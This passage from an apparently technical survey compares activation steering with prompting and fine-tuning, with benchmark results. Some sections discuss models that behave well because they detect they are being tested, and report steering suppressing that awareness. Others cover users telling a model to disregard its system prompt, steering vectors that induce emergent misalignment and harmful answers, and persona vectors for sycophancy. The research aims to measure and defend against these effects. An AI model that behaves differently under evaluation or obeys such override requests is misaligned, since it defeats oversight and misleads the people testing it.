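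Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), learns to reproduce this pattern without the instruction:

h′ = h + α × λ(h) × v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The user still sets α. Training finds the direction v, the weights w and the constant b, usually by making the steered activations match those that the instruction produced. Another version makes the instructed answers more probable. For personality traits, the model wrote 1,000 answers under instruction, judge models removed the failures, and the rest became the training data.

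If w · h + b is 0.9 at some token and α is 2, the program adds 1.8v. If w · h + b is −0.4, the program adds nothing. Unlike CLAS, PSR can't reverse the push, because λ is never negative.

Heyman and Vandeputte compared trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, choosing α so that every method reached a coherence of 80 out of 100. All the vectors in the table come from the version trained to match activations.

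| Layers steered | Strength | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Fixed | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| One | Per token | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| All | Fixed | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| All | Per token | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

Varying the strength helped considerably when one layer was steered but hardly at all when every layer was. The all-layer scores were already close to 100, which left little room for improvement. They were lower at the level of coherence that prompting achieved, but varying the strength still didn't help consistently there. Per-token strength scored about 5 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B, about 3 points lower on Llama-3.2-3B and about the same on Qwen.

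Measurements of the activations suggest why a constant vector can work so well. Later layers partly redistribute its effect, and the activations come to resemble those that a prompt produces. Training the vector also matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, a plain difference of means at one layer scored only 49.8, so most of the improvement to 98.8 came while the strength was still constant.

Per-token strength made a larger difference for instructions about the format of an answer. With one layer steered, and vectors trained to make correct answers more probable, four models followed 11% to 19% of these instructions at a fixed strength and 55% to 66% with PSR. The researchers set α to 1 for both methods without tuning it, so a better fixed strength might have narrowed this gap. With all layers steered, PSR did better on three of the four models.

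### Limiting the strength to the usual range

Another approach sets the strength by how far an activation can move before it looks abnormal. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) collects activations from prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour. At each token, it then uses the largest coefficient that keeps the steered activation within the range of those activations.

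Suppose the examples average 10 along the steering direction, and the limit is 4 units on either side of that average. An activation at 4 can move up 10 units, to 14, while one at 12 can move up only 2. An activation at 16 is past the limit, so the rule moves it back by 2.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the method first uses principal component analysis to keep the directions that account for 40% of the variation. It measures distance in units of the examples' spread along each direction (the Mahalanobis distance), and 95% of the examples fall within the limit. If no coefficient brings the activation inside the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest.

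A short formula gives the coefficient, so the method doesn't need gradient descent. The engineer needs only averages, spreads and a steering vector, and steers at the layers where the vector separates the two groups of examples.

The researchers tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their score is the share of the gap to 100% that steering closes, so raising the rate of intended answers from 60% to 80% scores 0.5. If steering lowers the rate, the score is negative and its size is the share of the original intended answers lost. The table shows averages over the six models. Higher perplexity means less natural text.

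| Method | One-token answers | Free text | Perplexity of free text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| In-distribution steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |

In-distribution steering changed behaviour much more than fixed-strength steering, with slightly less natural text. But Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed strengths, and their method often steered more strongly. In Gemma-2-2B, its average coefficient over layers and tokens was 0.21 on the hallucination task and 0.33 on the task about immediate rewards, compared with 0.08 for a fixed strength of 1. On refusal, the averages were closer, at 0.12 and 0.08, and the scores were almost identical (0.92 and 0.93). Some of the advantage may therefore come from stronger steering, which a better-tuned fixed coefficient could also provide.

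An adaptive rule doesn't prevent collapse by itself. The same tests included MERA, a 2025 method by Hedström and colleagues, which raises any activation that falls below a threshold, much as activation capping does. On the free-text refusal task in Llama-3.1-8B, MERA's perplexity reached 27.5, compared with 5.0 for a fixed strength of 1, and its score was −1, the lowest possible. Its threshold came from a spam-detection task, so the failure may be due more to reusing a threshold than to the rule.

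### Steering only the first tokens

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, a preprint dated 4 October 2026, keep the vector and coefficient fixed but stop steering early:

coefficient = α at the first k positions, and 0 afterwards

Counting starts at the last token of the prompt, so k = 1 changes only that token. This prefix steering needs no training beyond what an ordinary steering vector requires. For tone and safety, the vector is a difference of means computed from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences.

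Brief steering can have a lasting effect because later tokens attend to the altered activation and the resulting words become part of the context. In one example, when a user asked how to synthesise a dangerous drug, steering the last prompt token made OLMo 3 7B begin with "Sorry", and it continued to refuse without further steering.

The first word could explain that result, so tests of the final answer's format are more informative. In these tests, the model had to work through a maths problem and then state the answer in plain text or in a box. Steering only the first one or five tokens still affected the format, although the steering had stopped long before the model gave its answer.

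Zhu and Zhu also derive how much stronger a one-token push must be to replace a longer one:

strength at one token = strength at many tokens × (attention to all the steered tokens ÷ attention to that one token)

If five tokens each receive a push of 0.1, and the chosen token gets a quarter of their combined attention, the matching push is 0.4. The formula assumes that steering doesn't change the attention weights. Of the strengths tried, the formula's value came closest to reproducing the attention output of steering 128 tokens. But matching one layer's attention output doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, so the researchers chose the final strengths by experiment.

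The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and tested safety, sentiment, politeness and the two answer formats. Each method used the strength that changed behaviour most while keeping at least 80% of the model's unsteered capability score on a set of 50 tuning examples. Steering only the first few tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and preserved more accuracy on general knowledge or maths. On OLMo 3 7B, steering one token generally reduced capability less, while steering five gave more control. Gradually fading the vector, or adapting its strength at each token, gave more control than steering only the first few tokens in several settings, but didn't consistently improve both control and capability.

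The search over strengths was coarse, covering relative strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for added vectors. The best strength for steering every token may well lie between 0.1 and 1. If so, the comparison understates what full steering can do.

### What the user's number still controls

The four methods differ in what they leave for the user to adjust.

| Method | What sets the strength | Number the user can set | Same change for every input? |
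| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLAS | Learned weights applied to the activation | None built in | No |
| PSR | α times a learned, non-negative score | α | No |
| In-distribution steering | Distance from example activations | The distance limit | No |
| Prefix steering | α at the first k positions | α | Yes |

PSR comes closest to keeping a single adjustable number while adapting to the input. An α of 0 leaves the model unmodified, and a larger α increases the change wherever the learned score is positive. But an α of 1 can produce a large change at one token and none at the next, so PSR falls outside the strict definition of a global scalar control. With a fixed vector, by contrast, the engineer knows exactly what the program will add before seeing the prompt.

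The limit in in-distribution steering works less well as a control because no value turns the method off. Even with a limit of zero, the method would still move each activation as close as possible to the average of the examples.

A learned or fitted rule can also fail on inputs unlike those used to build it, as when the honesty steering lowered Llama-3.3-70B's general knowledge scores. Adaptive methods therefore need tests on unrelated prompts as much as fixed vectors do.

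The main scores for all four methods are averages or net changes, so they don't show whether the anti-steerable inputs were the ones that improved. An adaptive method that corrects 30 answers and spoils 10 gets the same net score as one that corrects 20 and spoils none. Comparing each prompt's result with and without steering, as Nguyen and colleagues did, would distinguish these cases.

Prefix steering is still a global scalar control, because it applies the same vector at the same positions for every prompt. It can reduce the damage from steering, but it can't steer two prompts with different strengths or in opposite directions. On positive sentiment, CLAS gained only 1.5 points over a fixed coefficient, so there is little reason to give up the simpler fixed coefficient for a behaviour like that.

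## When is steering a better choice than prompting or fine-tuning?

Prompting is usually the best method to try first, because it needs no training and beats steering in most direct comparisons on capable models. Steering can do better when a prompt has too little effect, or when users try to argue the model out of its instructions. It also allows finer adjustments than rewording a prompt does. But a fixed vector can't teach a model new facts or skills, so fine-tuning is the better choice for that.

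### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on one task. A model had to follow an instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The benchmark used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, each steered at two layers.

For each layer, the researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which included the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction from the concept's description.

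A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a 0 on any point makes the overall score 0. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five other instructions. The table shows averages over the two layers.

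| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

*AxBench* groups LoReFT with fine-tuning, although LoReFT leaves the weights unchanged and trains a small edit to the activations that varies with the input. LoReFT matched prompting on the smaller model, but prompting scored much higher on the larger one. Steering scored no higher on the larger model than on the smaller one. The difference of means, the calculation behind CAA, scored less than a quarter as much as prompting on the larger model.

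The task suits prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that developers train chat models to follow instructions, which makes the comparison with steering look unfair. This matters when judging steering as a technique, but less when choosing a method, because the model will usually have had that training. A more practical limitation is that many of the concepts concern particular words rather than broad traits. In Bas and Novak's test of 50 behaviours, steering matched prompting on personality traits.

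### How later methods changed the ranking

Four months later, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) described a method called RePS that trains better vectors. Each training example pairs an ordinary answer with one that includes the concept. Training makes the answer with the concept more probable relative to the ordinary one when the vector is added, and less probable when the activation's component along the vector is removed. Training also varies the vector's strength at random so that it works at more than one setting.

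| Model | Prompting | Steering vector (RePS) | LoRA (RePS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.49 | 1.23 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.55 | 1.27 | 0.98 |

The two larger models gave longer answers and were tested on only 100 concepts, so their scores can't be compared with those of the smaller models, but the methods can still be compared within each row. A single trained vector now beat LoRA on every model except the smallest. It also beat prompting at layer 10 of the smallest model (0.756 against 0.698), but prompting stayed clearly ahead on the other three models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA's low scores may partly reflect poor settings, since they could run only a limited search.

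Sparse autoencoders also did better once researchers selected features by their effect on the model's output. A feature that becomes active when the model reads about a concept often has little effect on what the model writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), the new selection method nearly tripled the autoencoder's *AxBench* score on Gemma-2-9B. At layer 31, the selected features scored highest among the methods that act on activations.

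Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Steering with these features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches, so the result shows that some features steer well, but a user who wants a particular concept may find no good feature for it.

They also chose a separate strength for each feature, which took 400 answers per feature (20 at each of 20 strengths). Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, avoid this search by training the coefficient α and the vector v together. After one training step, the added vector αv changes by

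(change in α) × v + α × (change in v) + (change in α) × (change in v)

Suppose the coefficient α is 50 and a typical entry of the vector v is 0.02. If training moves both by 0.01, the change in α shifts an entry of αv by 0.0002, while the change in v shifts it by 0.5. Updates to v then cause large swings, and updates to α have almost no effect. Bao and colleagues show that the two step sizes should be inversely related, so that as a model gets wider, α takes larger steps and v takes smaller ones. With steps of 0.5 for α and 0.0002 for v, each shifts an entry by 0.01. An engineer still has to tune the training settings, but only once for each layer of a model.

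With this training, vectors added to only a few prompt tokens scored higher on *AxBench* than vectors added throughout the text. This agrees with Zhu and Zhu's finding that steering briefly can keep much of the effect of steering every token.

### Tone and topic in summaries

The *AxBench* tasks require the model to include something that doesn't belong in the answer. Most practical requests are more modest, such as a summary that is simpler or more positive. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025; Findings of EACL 2026) tested requests like these on 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat messages, news articles and scientific papers, and the researchers built each difference-of-means vector from 100 pairs of texts.

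The table gives results for news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama. A prompt "for" the property asks for more of the topic, a more positive tone, simpler language or more toxicity.

| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt for it | Steering at 1 | Steering at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focus on the topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
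| Difficulty of the language | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At a strength of 1, steering did about as well as a prompt. At a strength of 2, it had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment, but the text became harder to read again. Prompting and steering were about equally effective in larger models, so the case for steering was strongest for models too small to follow instructions well.

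Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries. Strong steering made the models invent facts that fitted the requested tone, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and at higher strengths the text became repetitive. Invented facts are more dangerous than repetition in a summary because the text still reads well.

Combining a prompt with a steering vector gave the strongest control. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, a steering strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 without one. At equal strength, the combination could damage the text more than steering alone, so its advantage comes from using a lower strength. Braun and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and they scored the text with automatic measures rather than human readers.

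### Changing behaviour and adding knowledge

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, build vectors from a model's own mistakes, so no one has to write contrasting prompts. Their program gives the model multiple-choice questions and collects the wrong answers. If the model answers "London" when asked for the capital of France, the question with "Paris" becomes a positive example and the question with "London" a negative one. The vector is again the difference between the average activations for the positive and negative examples.

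They tested this and two variants on 18 tasks with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 10.1 percentage points on tests of social bias, 5.2 on moral judgement, and 34.8 on two alignment tests, which cover truthfulness and sycophancy. On science questions and law-school admission questions, the vectors helped one model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, but helped the other two little or not at all.

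The largest gain came with a loss of accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The vectors for truthfulness and sycophancy lowered MMLU accuracy by 13 and 21 points, because the search had chosen strengths as high as 8 and 32. Capping the strength at 5 reduced the average loss to 9 points. Most of the other vectors left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged.

The results on knowledge are weak because a vector adds the same αv whatever the question is, while a LoRA update adds an amount that depends on the input. Suppose a model has to learn that one new author was born in Lagos and another in Oslo. A fixed vector that makes "Lagos" more likely does so for both authors. Fine-tuning can make the change depend on the name, as it did with Zare Zade and colleagues' invented authors. A prompt can also supply new facts, if they fit in the text and the model can use them. Steering can at best help a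 model apply facts it has already learned.

Steering can add to the behavioural improvements from other methods. Cui and Chen prompted a model with ten examples drawn from questions it had got wrong. Steering alone wasn't consistently better than these examples, but using both improved the results by a further 2 to 4 points on bias and morality and 16 to 18 points on the alignment tests.

There is much less evidence comparing steering with fine-tuning. It comes from one 2023 model, Vicuna-7B, and one benchmark, TruthfulQA. Steering raised accuracy by 22 points and fine-tuning by 9, and fine-tuning gave no detectable benefit to a model that already had the steering vector. The comparison used a fine-tuned model that other people had published, so a better training run might have closed the gap.

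### Can a prompt act as a dial?

Models may have learned to respond in a graded way to a number in a prompt, even though it is only text. In August 2026, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, using 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They asked each model to copy a sentence exactly while thinking about something else, such as bread, "at intensity 2 out of 4".

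To measure the response, they made a direction for each concept. For bread, they took the activation at the end of "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 99 unrelated words. They then measured how far the activations lay along this direction while the model copied the sentence. The table shows how far a plain instruction to think about the concept, or not to, moved the activations, in units of the normal variation between sentences. The last column shows how well the order of the measured signals matched the four requested levels.

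| Model | Rise when told to think about it | Fall when told not to | Rank correlation with level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| GLM 5.2 (744B) | 7.11 | −0.13 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

At least 11 of the 25 models had a correlation above 0.9, so a prompt can roughly adjust an internal signal. Neither larger nor newer models were better at this, and within most families the newer models scored lower overall.

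Prompting also controls the signal mainly in one direction. Telling a model not to think about bread usually brought the signal back to the level it has with no instruction, and rarely much below. A steering vector can lower it further with a negative coefficient.

A rank correlation records only the order of the signals. Signals of 1, 2, 3 and 100 would give a perfect correlation of 1.00, although the last step is far larger than the others. The researchers also measured each model's signal at the layer where the correlation was highest. Most importantly, the copied sentence was the same at every level, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt can make a model's writing 25% or 75% more polite. Changing the number of examples in a prompt also gives graded control because, according to Bigelow and colleagues, each example shifts the model's belief much as steering does. However, an operator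 can only add or remove whole examples.

### Users who push back, and long conversations

Other text in the conversation can weaken a prompt's effect, including a user's request to ignore it. The RePS study tested this with 20 simple rules about what answers must leave out. The users' messages told the model to disregard its system prompt. One defence put the rule in that prompt, and the other subtracted a steering vector. Scores again run from 0 to 2.

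| Defence | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| System prompt after the user's message | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Steering vector (RePS) | 0.87 | 0.73 |

In a separate test on *AxBench* concepts without an attack, the system prompt did better than the vector (1.30 against 1.04 on the 12-billion-parameter model). The attack worked better on larger models, probably because a model that follows instructions well also follows the instruction to ignore earlier ones. Steering therefore looks like a better choice than prompting for a rule that users have a reason to break.

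Wu and colleagues also filled the prompt with more and more examples of answers that broke the rule. The vector kept its effect much better than a system prompt at the start of the text, and about as well as one placed after the user's message. They added the vector to the last 100 tokens of the prompt and to the answer, so its strength didn't depend on how much text came before, whereas the model has to attend to a system prompt at the start across all of that text.

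This is only indirect evidence about long conversations, because it comes from hostile prompts rather than dozens of ordinary turns in which a persona or tone might fade. Bao and colleagues found that their prompt-only vectors could keep working with about 1,000 tokens of context in Qwen2.5-32B, which is still a short conversation. A program can add a vector at every token, however long the conversation gets, but the behaviour it produces may still change with the subject.

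### What each method costs to run

Prompting works through an ordinary text interface, but customers of a closed model depend on the provider for steering and fine-tuning.

Steering vectors are quick to make and take up little storage. Cui and Chen needed about 103 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor to build, tune and test a vector on a benchmark of 4,000 questions. A vector for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up less than 10 kilobytes, while a LoRA adapter trained on a compressed model takes up around 50 megabytes. An operator could keep thousands of vectors and choose one for each request.

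Steering also adds very little computation per token. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the residual stream has 8,192 entries, so adding a vector at one layer takes 8,192 multiplications and additions, compared with about 70 billion for the model itself. A prompt takes up space in the context, and every new token attends to it. An engineer can merge a LoRA update into the weights so that it adds no computation, but then every request gets the same change. Keeping separate adapters for different users adds computation at each token.

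The harder problem in steering a large model is engineering. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so server software splits each layer across several processors and discards most activations as soon as it has used them. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) wraps selected layers in code that can record activations or add a vector while the model runs across these processors. It reports running five Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on four 48-gigabyte processors, at average speeds of 17 to 28.5 tokens per second.

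Recording activations takes much more memory than steering. Saving one activation per layer for each of 1,500 tokens in the 80-layer Llama takes about 2 gigabytes, while the steering vector takes 16 kilobytes.

These speeds need independent confirmation. The caption of the speed summary still contains a note to replace "dummy values" with measured results, and another table lists steering at layers 35 and 62 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 32 layers. Desai and colleagues also claim that steering doesn't slow the model down, but they give no timings for the same models without steering. Their 41-fold speed-up is over another tool for reading activations.

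Steering is easy to switch off between requests, but harder to switch off in the middle of a conversation. Servers store the attention keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If the operator sets the coefficient to 0 halfway through, the model still attends to keys and values computed under steering. The server can remove these by processing the conversation again without the vector, but the words the model wrote while steered remain in the text and can still influence its later output. Deleting a system prompt halfway through leaves the same kind of trace.

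### Steering as a research tool

Steering also lets developers test why a model behaves as it does. A model may behave well in safety tests because it detects that it is being tested. Kowalski and colleagues, citing Anthropic's 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5, note that laboratories use steering and probes to suppress awareness of being evaluated.

Suppose, for example, that a model behaves badly in 2% of test scenarios, and in 10% when researchers subtract a vector for "this is a test". This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But if a random vector of the same length raises the rate to 9%, most of the increase probably comes from disturbing the model in general.

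Prompting and fine-tuning suit this purpose less well. A prompt stating that the situation is real may itself make the model more likely to treat it as a test, and fine-tuning changes the model being tested. Anthropic used similar reasoning in its experiments with emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A steering vector can succeed in a research test even if it works only on the chosen scenarios and makes the model worse at everything else. In a public product, it would need to work on requests nobody anticipated, and none of the comparisons above took place in a public product. According to Kowalski and colleagues, leading laboratories already use activation probes as safeguards in their products, but these probes read activations without changing them.

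## Does fine-tuning do the same thing inside the model?

Sometimes it does, in part. Fixed vectors can reproduce much of what reinforcement learning does to a model, and part of what some light fine-tuning does. They work less well when training teaches a model something new or makes its behaviour depend on the input. Even when a vector reproduces the result of training, training may have changed the model in a different way.

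### Steering written into the weights

An engineer can store a steering vector in a model's weights. The last matrix of a feed-forward network, W, turns a list of inputs x into the output that joins the residual stream. Many models also add a fixed list of numbers b, called a bias:

output = Wx + b

Steering at the end of the layer adds αv to this, which gives

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

A model with the bias b + αv therefore computes exactly what the steered model computes, provided that steering adds the vector at every token, as a bias does. Changing the bias can't reproduce prefix steering or CAA's steering only after the user's prompt.

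Fixed gains can also be merged into the weights. Let S be a matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Scaling the inputs gives W(Sx) = (WS)x, and scaling the outputs gives S(Wx) = (SW)x. For example, if W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), a gain of 2 on the first input has the same effect as changing the rows to (2, 1) and (2, −1).

Fine-tuning usually makes a richer change. It replaces W with W + ΔW, which adds ΔWx to the output, and this amount depends on the input. The simplest LoRA, of rank 1, adds

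(a · x)u

where a and u are two learned lists of numbers. The direction u is fixed, but a · x sets its strength separately for each token. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, describe this as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

Such a LoRA can still behave like a fixed vector. Suppose two tokens have the inputs (5, 1, 0) and (5, −2, 3). If a is (0.2, 0, 0), both get a strength of 1, as they would with a fixed vector. If a is (0, 1, 0), the first gets 1 and the second −2, so the LoRA pushes them in opposite directions. Training could produce either, so only experiments can show which one it produced.

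The methods also differ in how many numbers they can adjust. The table uses Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries and whose 32 layers each have a feed-forward network with 14,336 inner entries.

| Change | Adjustable numbers | Can the added amount depend on the input? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | no |
| Steering vector at every layer | 131,072 | no |
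| Gains on the inputs to every attention output matrix | 131,072 | yes |
| LoRA of rank 8 on every attention and feed-forward matrix | about 21 million | yes |
| Full fine-tuning | about 8 billion | yes |

Comparing parameter counts alone can be misleading. A rank-1 LoRA on a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters, only twice as many as one vector, but the change it makes can depend on the input.

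### Learning to love cats from lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers use a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard anything that hints at cats and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

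Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student mainly learns a steering vector. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rank-8 LoRA on 10,000 examples, which raised the share of cat answers from 2.0% to 67.7%. They then compared two vectors:

teacher vector = average activation with the cat prompt − average with a neutral prompt

student vector = average activation after fine-tuning − average before it

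During training, the student's activations shifted more and more in the direction of the teacher vector. In a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the shift had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the teacher vector.

To test whether the student vector caused the preference, Blank and colleagues reset the trained student's activations along that direction to their values in the original model. This removed more than half of the preference. Adding the vector to the original model produced many cat answers, though fewer than training did. When they removed the teacher vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student.

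A vector can link cats to numbers because it changes many outputs at once. It makes "cat" more likely in answers about animals and slightly changes which digits the model tends to produce. A student can match those digits by learning the vector, which also makes it more likely to answer "cat". The effect on digits is specific to each model, which explains why students of other sizes didn't learn the cat preference from the same teacher. In four other Qwen2.5 models, the share of cat answers changed by between −3.7 and 0.7 percentage points.

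The account also predicts which traits a student will learn. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn a preference for those that steering could make Qwen prefer (correlation 0.752). Steering had no effect for four of the animals, and students did not learn to prefer any of those four.

But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the student often prefers the animal only under some system prompts. If it had learned only a fixed bias, it would prefer the animal under any prompt. They trained Qwen students to prefer wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, the students named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% when the prompt called the model Qwen. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

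Nief and colleagues also switched the LoRA on at some tokens and off at others. In students trained with the Qwen prompt, switching it on only at the word "Qwen" kept most of the preference for cats and eagles, while switching it on everywhere else kept very little. At ranks below 64, the strongest single direction in the LoRA was enough to produce most of the effect. These results fit the rank-1 formula, since the student learned something like a steering vector, a fixed direction u, and also learned to add it strongly at one word and weakly elsewhere.

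Both studies found that the preference disappears with full fine-tuning. For wolves with the Qwen prompt, it peaked at 50.4% with a rank-32 LoRA and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. Blank and colleagues also found that the effect appeared with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, even when both fitted the numbers equally well. Subliminal learning therefore shows that a small LoRA can learn a steering vector, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning generally does.

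### Misalignment from insecure code

Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tested whether a vector taken from such a model could cause the same behaviour in the original model.

The researchers fine-tuned six models with LoRA on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. They ran the same requests, without the answers, through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in activations at each layer. They then added three times this average to the original model's activations at two to four layers, while it processed the prompt and generated its first three tokens. The table shows the percentage of answers to 313 harmful requests that were both harmful and coherent.

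| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every model, but that doesn't show it reproduced everything fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning made Gemma and Llama slightly less harmful on this test, so steering had an effect on them that training didn't. The coefficient of 3 also made the steering three times as large as the average change from training. When the researchers steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B at a coefficient of 1, which matches that average change, only 1 of the 313 answers was harmful, compared with 37.4% at 2.5.

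As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with 6,000 examples of secure code. The resulting vector produced no harmful answers, and nearly all the answers were coherent, so the effect depends on what the vector contains. But the model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time. Training had weakened its safety behaviour in a way the average change in activations didn't capture.

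Fine-tuning also had side effects that were mostly absent with steering. When the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B gave a harmful answer, it often added irrelevant code, scoring 40 out of 100 on a measure of this, compared with 11 for the steered model. The exact size of the steering effect is uncertain, since the study reports both 23.3% and 33.6% for what appears to be the same setting on this model.

### Steering during training

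If training shifts a model along a known direction, an engineer may be able to prevent the shift. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, described persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. A program builds each vector from a plain-language description of the trait.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on refining language models after their initial training, describes three uses for these vectors. Engineers can monitor a trait by measuring activations along its vector. If fine-tuning has strengthened the trait, they can subtract the vector when the model is in use. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning, though this seems counterproductive.

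Adding the vector during training can keep the model from learning an unwanted trait. Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks sycophancy and the second tracks skill at a task. The training examples show both, so the model would fit them best by shifting its activations by (1, 2). If the engineer adds (1, 0) throughout training, the weights only need to learn the remaining shift of (0, 2). When the engineer removes the vector afterwards, the model keeps the skill without the sycophancy.

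This works cleanly only if the unwanted change is the same for every input. If the examples are sycophantic about poetry but not about maths, a constant vector adds too little sycophancy for poetry and too much for maths, and training will adjust the weights to make up the difference. The subliminal-learning results under different system prompts show that a model can learn such conditions even when nobody intends it to.

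### Scaling the difference between two models

An engineer can also turn fine-tuning itself into a control with one number. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives ΔW, and a number λ can then set how much of it to add:

weights = original weights + λΔW

At 0 the model is unmodified, at 1 it is the fine-tuned model, and at −1 the change is reversed. *WAQS* (2026) describes adding or negating these differences, known as task arithmetic, as a way to edit a model without further training. But someone has to fine-tune a model to get the difference, so the method does not avoid retraining.

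The same λ can change the activations differently for different inputs. Suppose ΔW has the rows (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1). At λ = 1, it adds (1, 0) for the input (5, 0) and (0, 0.5) for the input (0, 5). A steering vector made from the average change would add (0.5, 0.25) for both inputs, which matches neither change. This is one way a vector taken from a fine-tuned model can miss what training did, as the one from secure code seems to have done.

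The misalignment results don't show whether scaling weights works better than steering, because they compare the full vector at a coefficient of 3 with fine-tuned weights at λ = 1. At λ = 3, the fine-tuned model might have given more harmful answers too, or its output might have collapsed. A fair test would compare the side effects of the two methods at settings where they change the model's behaviour equally. Meral and colleagues also mention a method by Kunda and colleagues (2026) that converts a weight difference into steering vectors. The conversion is a first-order approximation, so it should be most accurate for small changes.

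### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, such as correct answers to maths problems. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the improvement from this training fixed vectors could reproduce. They used five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and tasks in maths, science, programming and following instructions.

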